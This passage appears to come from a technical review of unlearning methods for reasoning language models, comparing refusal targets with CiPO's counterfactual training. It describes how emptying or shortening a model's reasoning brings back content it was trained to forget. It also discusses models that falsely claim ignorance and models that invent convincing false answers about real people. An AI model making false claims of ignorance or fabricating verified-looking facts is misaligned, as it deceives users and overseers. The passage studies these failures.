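| Answer IDK | 0.679 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.5597 |
| Direct IDK | 0.695 | 0.343 | 0.407 | 0.4818 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.604 | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.6045 |

The average is the unweighted mean of the other three columns. Utility combines four measures of the model's answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts. Answer forgetting is high when answers to forget-set questions no longer resemble the original answers. For reasoning forgetting, a program matches each sentence of the original trace with the most similar sentence in the new one, and a judge model rates how much of the answer the new trace reveals.

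Reasoned IDK loses its lead as the forget set grows. With ten authors, it scored 0.4758, against 0.4737 for Answer IDK. With twenty, Reasoned IDK scored 0.4002, below the 0.4547 for gradient ascent on the reasoning alone. It also damaged the model faster. The researchers stopped training before utility fell below 0.6, so Reasoned IDK got only two passes through the two-author data, compared with four for the other targets.

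Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, repeated the Reasoned IDK training and had a judge model sort the final answers. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Leaked the fact | Refused | Invented an answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 13 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 200 | 136 | 8 | 25 | 31 |
| 20 | 400 | 334 | 28 | 26 | 12 |

On the larger sets, a method that trains models to refuse produced refusals in only 4% and 7% of cases. This is probably partly because training was weak. Maccoby and Wang kept the original settings, which cut the learning rate to a fifth for these sets and stop training at the same utility limit.

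They also object to the way R-TOFU scores forgetting. A harmless trace that begins by restating the question loses points because it resembles the original trace, while a trace of 1,000 full stops scores well. R²MU, a version of RMU for reasoning models, produced such traces, and at least 95% of its non-leaking answers were gibberish. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) likewise warns that other factors can distort measurements of unlearning in a reasoning model.

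### Skipping the reasoning

A user who controls how the model generates text can cut its reasoning short. Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. ZeroThink forces the reasoning to be empty, and LessThink replaces it with a short remark that the model can answer without much thought.

When the model reasoned normally, most methods steadily reduced the overlap between its answers and the ones it was trained to forget. With short or empty reasoning, the overlap fell more slowly and sometimes ended up higher. After four passes of Direct IDK, the model still gave much of the original content when its reasoning was short or empty. It seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but this is doubtful because the paper's main results give Direct IDK an answer-forgetting score of only 0.343 after the same number of passes.

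A likely explanation is that the refusal depends on the text before it. Direct IDK trains the model to apologize in its reasoning and then refuse. If the reasoning is empty, the model has to answer from a starting point this training didn't include. Plain refusal training has the same weakness when someone supplies the first words of the original answer.

### CiPO: reasoning toward a false answer

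Li and colleagues reject refusal targets, partly because the reasoning before a refusal can still leak the information the model is supposed to forget. CiPO (Counterfactual Unlearning through Iterative Preference Optimization) instead trains the model to reason its way to an invented answer.

The original model writes its own training data. Given a question and its true answer, it writes a plausible false answer that changes all the facts, then writes reasoning that leads to the false answer. In one example, the question asks for the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The true answer is Wei-Jun Chen and the invented one is Shun-Lin Kao. The reasoning for the false answer includes a step to "confirm the birth date" and concludes that it matches.

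After a few passes of ordinary fine-tuning on this data, the preference training begins. One round works as follows:

1. The current model answers every forget-set question, and the researchers keep both its reasoning and its answer.
2. They pair each of these fresh replies, $y_{t-1}$, with the invented reply to the same question, $y_c$. The invented reply is the preferred one and stays the same in every round.
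3. They update the model to make the invented reply more likely relative to the fresh one.
4. The updated model answers the questions again, which supplies the dispreferred replies for the next round.

The preference loss in the third step is SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and corrects for length:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

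Here γ is the margin by which the invented reply should be preferred. Two further terms, both cross-entropy losses, train directly on the invented replies and on the retain set.

A fixed set of dispreferred replies would miss paraphrases of the original answer, and forgetting was much less effective when Li and colleagues used one. But the algorithm doesn't check whether a newly generated reply leaks anything, so it also trains the model away from harmless replies, including refusals.

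### CiPO against the refusal targets

The clearest comparison uses 260 questions about real people that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B could already answer. A random half of the questions formed the forget set, and the rest formed the retain set. The leak score is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much of the answer the reasoning reveals.

| Version | Correct on forget set | Leak score | Correct on retain set |
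|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0% | 0.79 | 79.1% |
| Answer IDK | 5.4% | 0.64 | 10.4% |
| Direct IDK | 26.4% | 0.25 | 39.3% |
| Reasoned IDK | 55.0% | 0.53 | 49.6% |
| CiPO | 31.8% | 0.44 | 81.5% |

CiPO was the only one of these methods that preserved answers to the retain questions. However, the abstract's claim that CiPO completely removes the knowledge is wrong, since the model still answered almost a third of the forget-set questions correctly. A second model, based on Qwen3-8B, answered none of the retain questions after training with Reasoned IDK and 74% after training with CiPO.

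The test is unusually hard for models trained to refuse. Because the split was random, such a model may have to refuse some questions about a person and answer others, with nothing in the questions to show which are which. CiPO avoids this problem because it doesn't train its model to refuse.

When two R-TOFU authors had to be forgotten, Reasoned IDK forgot more than CiPO (0.74 against 0.55 for answers) but had lower utility (0.49 against 0.67). With twenty authors, CiPO scored higher on utility and both kinds of forgetting. R-TOFU's average can rank a method first despite low utility. In the two-author test, Direct IDK had the highest average (0.68, against 0.59 for CiPO), although its utility was only 0.21.

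Li and colleagues also report that all three refusal versions scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while CiPO solved 56% and the original model 62%. The zeros need caution because the refusal versions score almost exactly like the fine-tuned model released with R-TOFU, which the team had found was already broken. That model scored zero on GSM8K and about 24% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues say they trained a sound replacement and used it throughout, so either refusal training did the same damage or those runs started from the wrong model. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refusal baseline still solved 47% of a harder set of maths problems, down from 55%, so refusal training doesn't have to destroy this ability.

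CiPO's traces also make invented answers riskier, because a false claim about a real person is more convincing after several sentences in which the model appears to check it.

### Later refusal methods

Yan and colleagues also train the model to refuse, but they start from its own reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites each reasoning trace that leaks the target information, keeping the style but making the reasoning become uncertain and end in a refusal. The researchers then freeze the model and train a short sequence of artificial tokens that, when added to the prompt, makes the model produce such replies. Finally, they train the model to behave this way without the added tokens.

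When trained to forget two authors, the Llama model scored 0.83 for answer forgetting and 0.63 for reasoning forgetting, compared with 0.37 and 0.29 for the paper's refusal baseline. Its utility was also higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.60. In a test with ten authors, paraphrases, role play and repeated questioning lowered answer forgetting only from 0.84 to between 0.78 and 0.80. The method's naturalness score of 0.92 may not measure the trained model's replies, because the appendix gives the same figure for the rewritten training examples.

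Maccoby and Wang's system, REDaCT, makes a model refuse without changing its weights. A small classifier checks the finished reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system discards the rest and inserts a few learned vectors that steer the model to end its reasoning and refuse. REDaCT refused every forget-set question, but the researchers had trained the vectors on those questions. It still refused at least 93% of new, indirect questions. REDaCT resembles a filter such as CURaTE, but acts inside the reply.

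*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) uses DeepSeek to write target responses in which the model reasons about whether a question falls within the scope of the unlearning, then explicitly refuses to answer. The reasoning can be accurate even if the model still has the knowledge, because the model doesn't have to claim ignorance.

### A report or a script?

In Reasoned IDK's traces, the model claims ignorance, which is false when training starts. The model has just learned 20 answers about Xin Lee Williams, yet in the training text it wonders who that is. GPT-4o wrote this text and was prompted to make the reasoning "look as if a language model is genuinely trying to reason". The claim of ignorance could become true if the training also erased the facts, but nothing in the loss requires that. Even then, the closing line, that the information was not in the training data, would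 still be false.

Like CURaTE's "I don't know", REDaCT's claims of ignorance are false, because the model's weights are unchanged. With trained uncertainty, the reasoning may not even control the answer. When Yan and colleagues trained only the uncertain reasoning, answer forgetting fell from 0.84 to 0.36, so the model often reasoned its way to uncertainty and then answered anyway. (This follows the paper's text, since the labels in its table are the other way round.)

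The simplest way to test a model's stated uncertainty is to have it answer without reasoning first. If it then names the Northern Star Award, the uncertainty was false. A wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that the uncertainty was real.

Asking the model about a newly invented author would also help. If it makes up an award for that author and claims ignorance only about Williams, it has probably learned to recite uncertainty when it sees certain names.

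The most direct test of whether the reasoning reflects the model's state or follows a script would be to restore the knowledge. The developer could fine-tune the unlearned model on a short article that mentions the award, confirm with multiple-choice questions that it has learned the fact, and then ask the original question. The model should now recall the award in its reasoning if that reasoning reflects its state, but would still question who Williams is if it is following a script. Fine-tuning a second copy on an article about someone else would show whether the extra training alone had removed the refusal.
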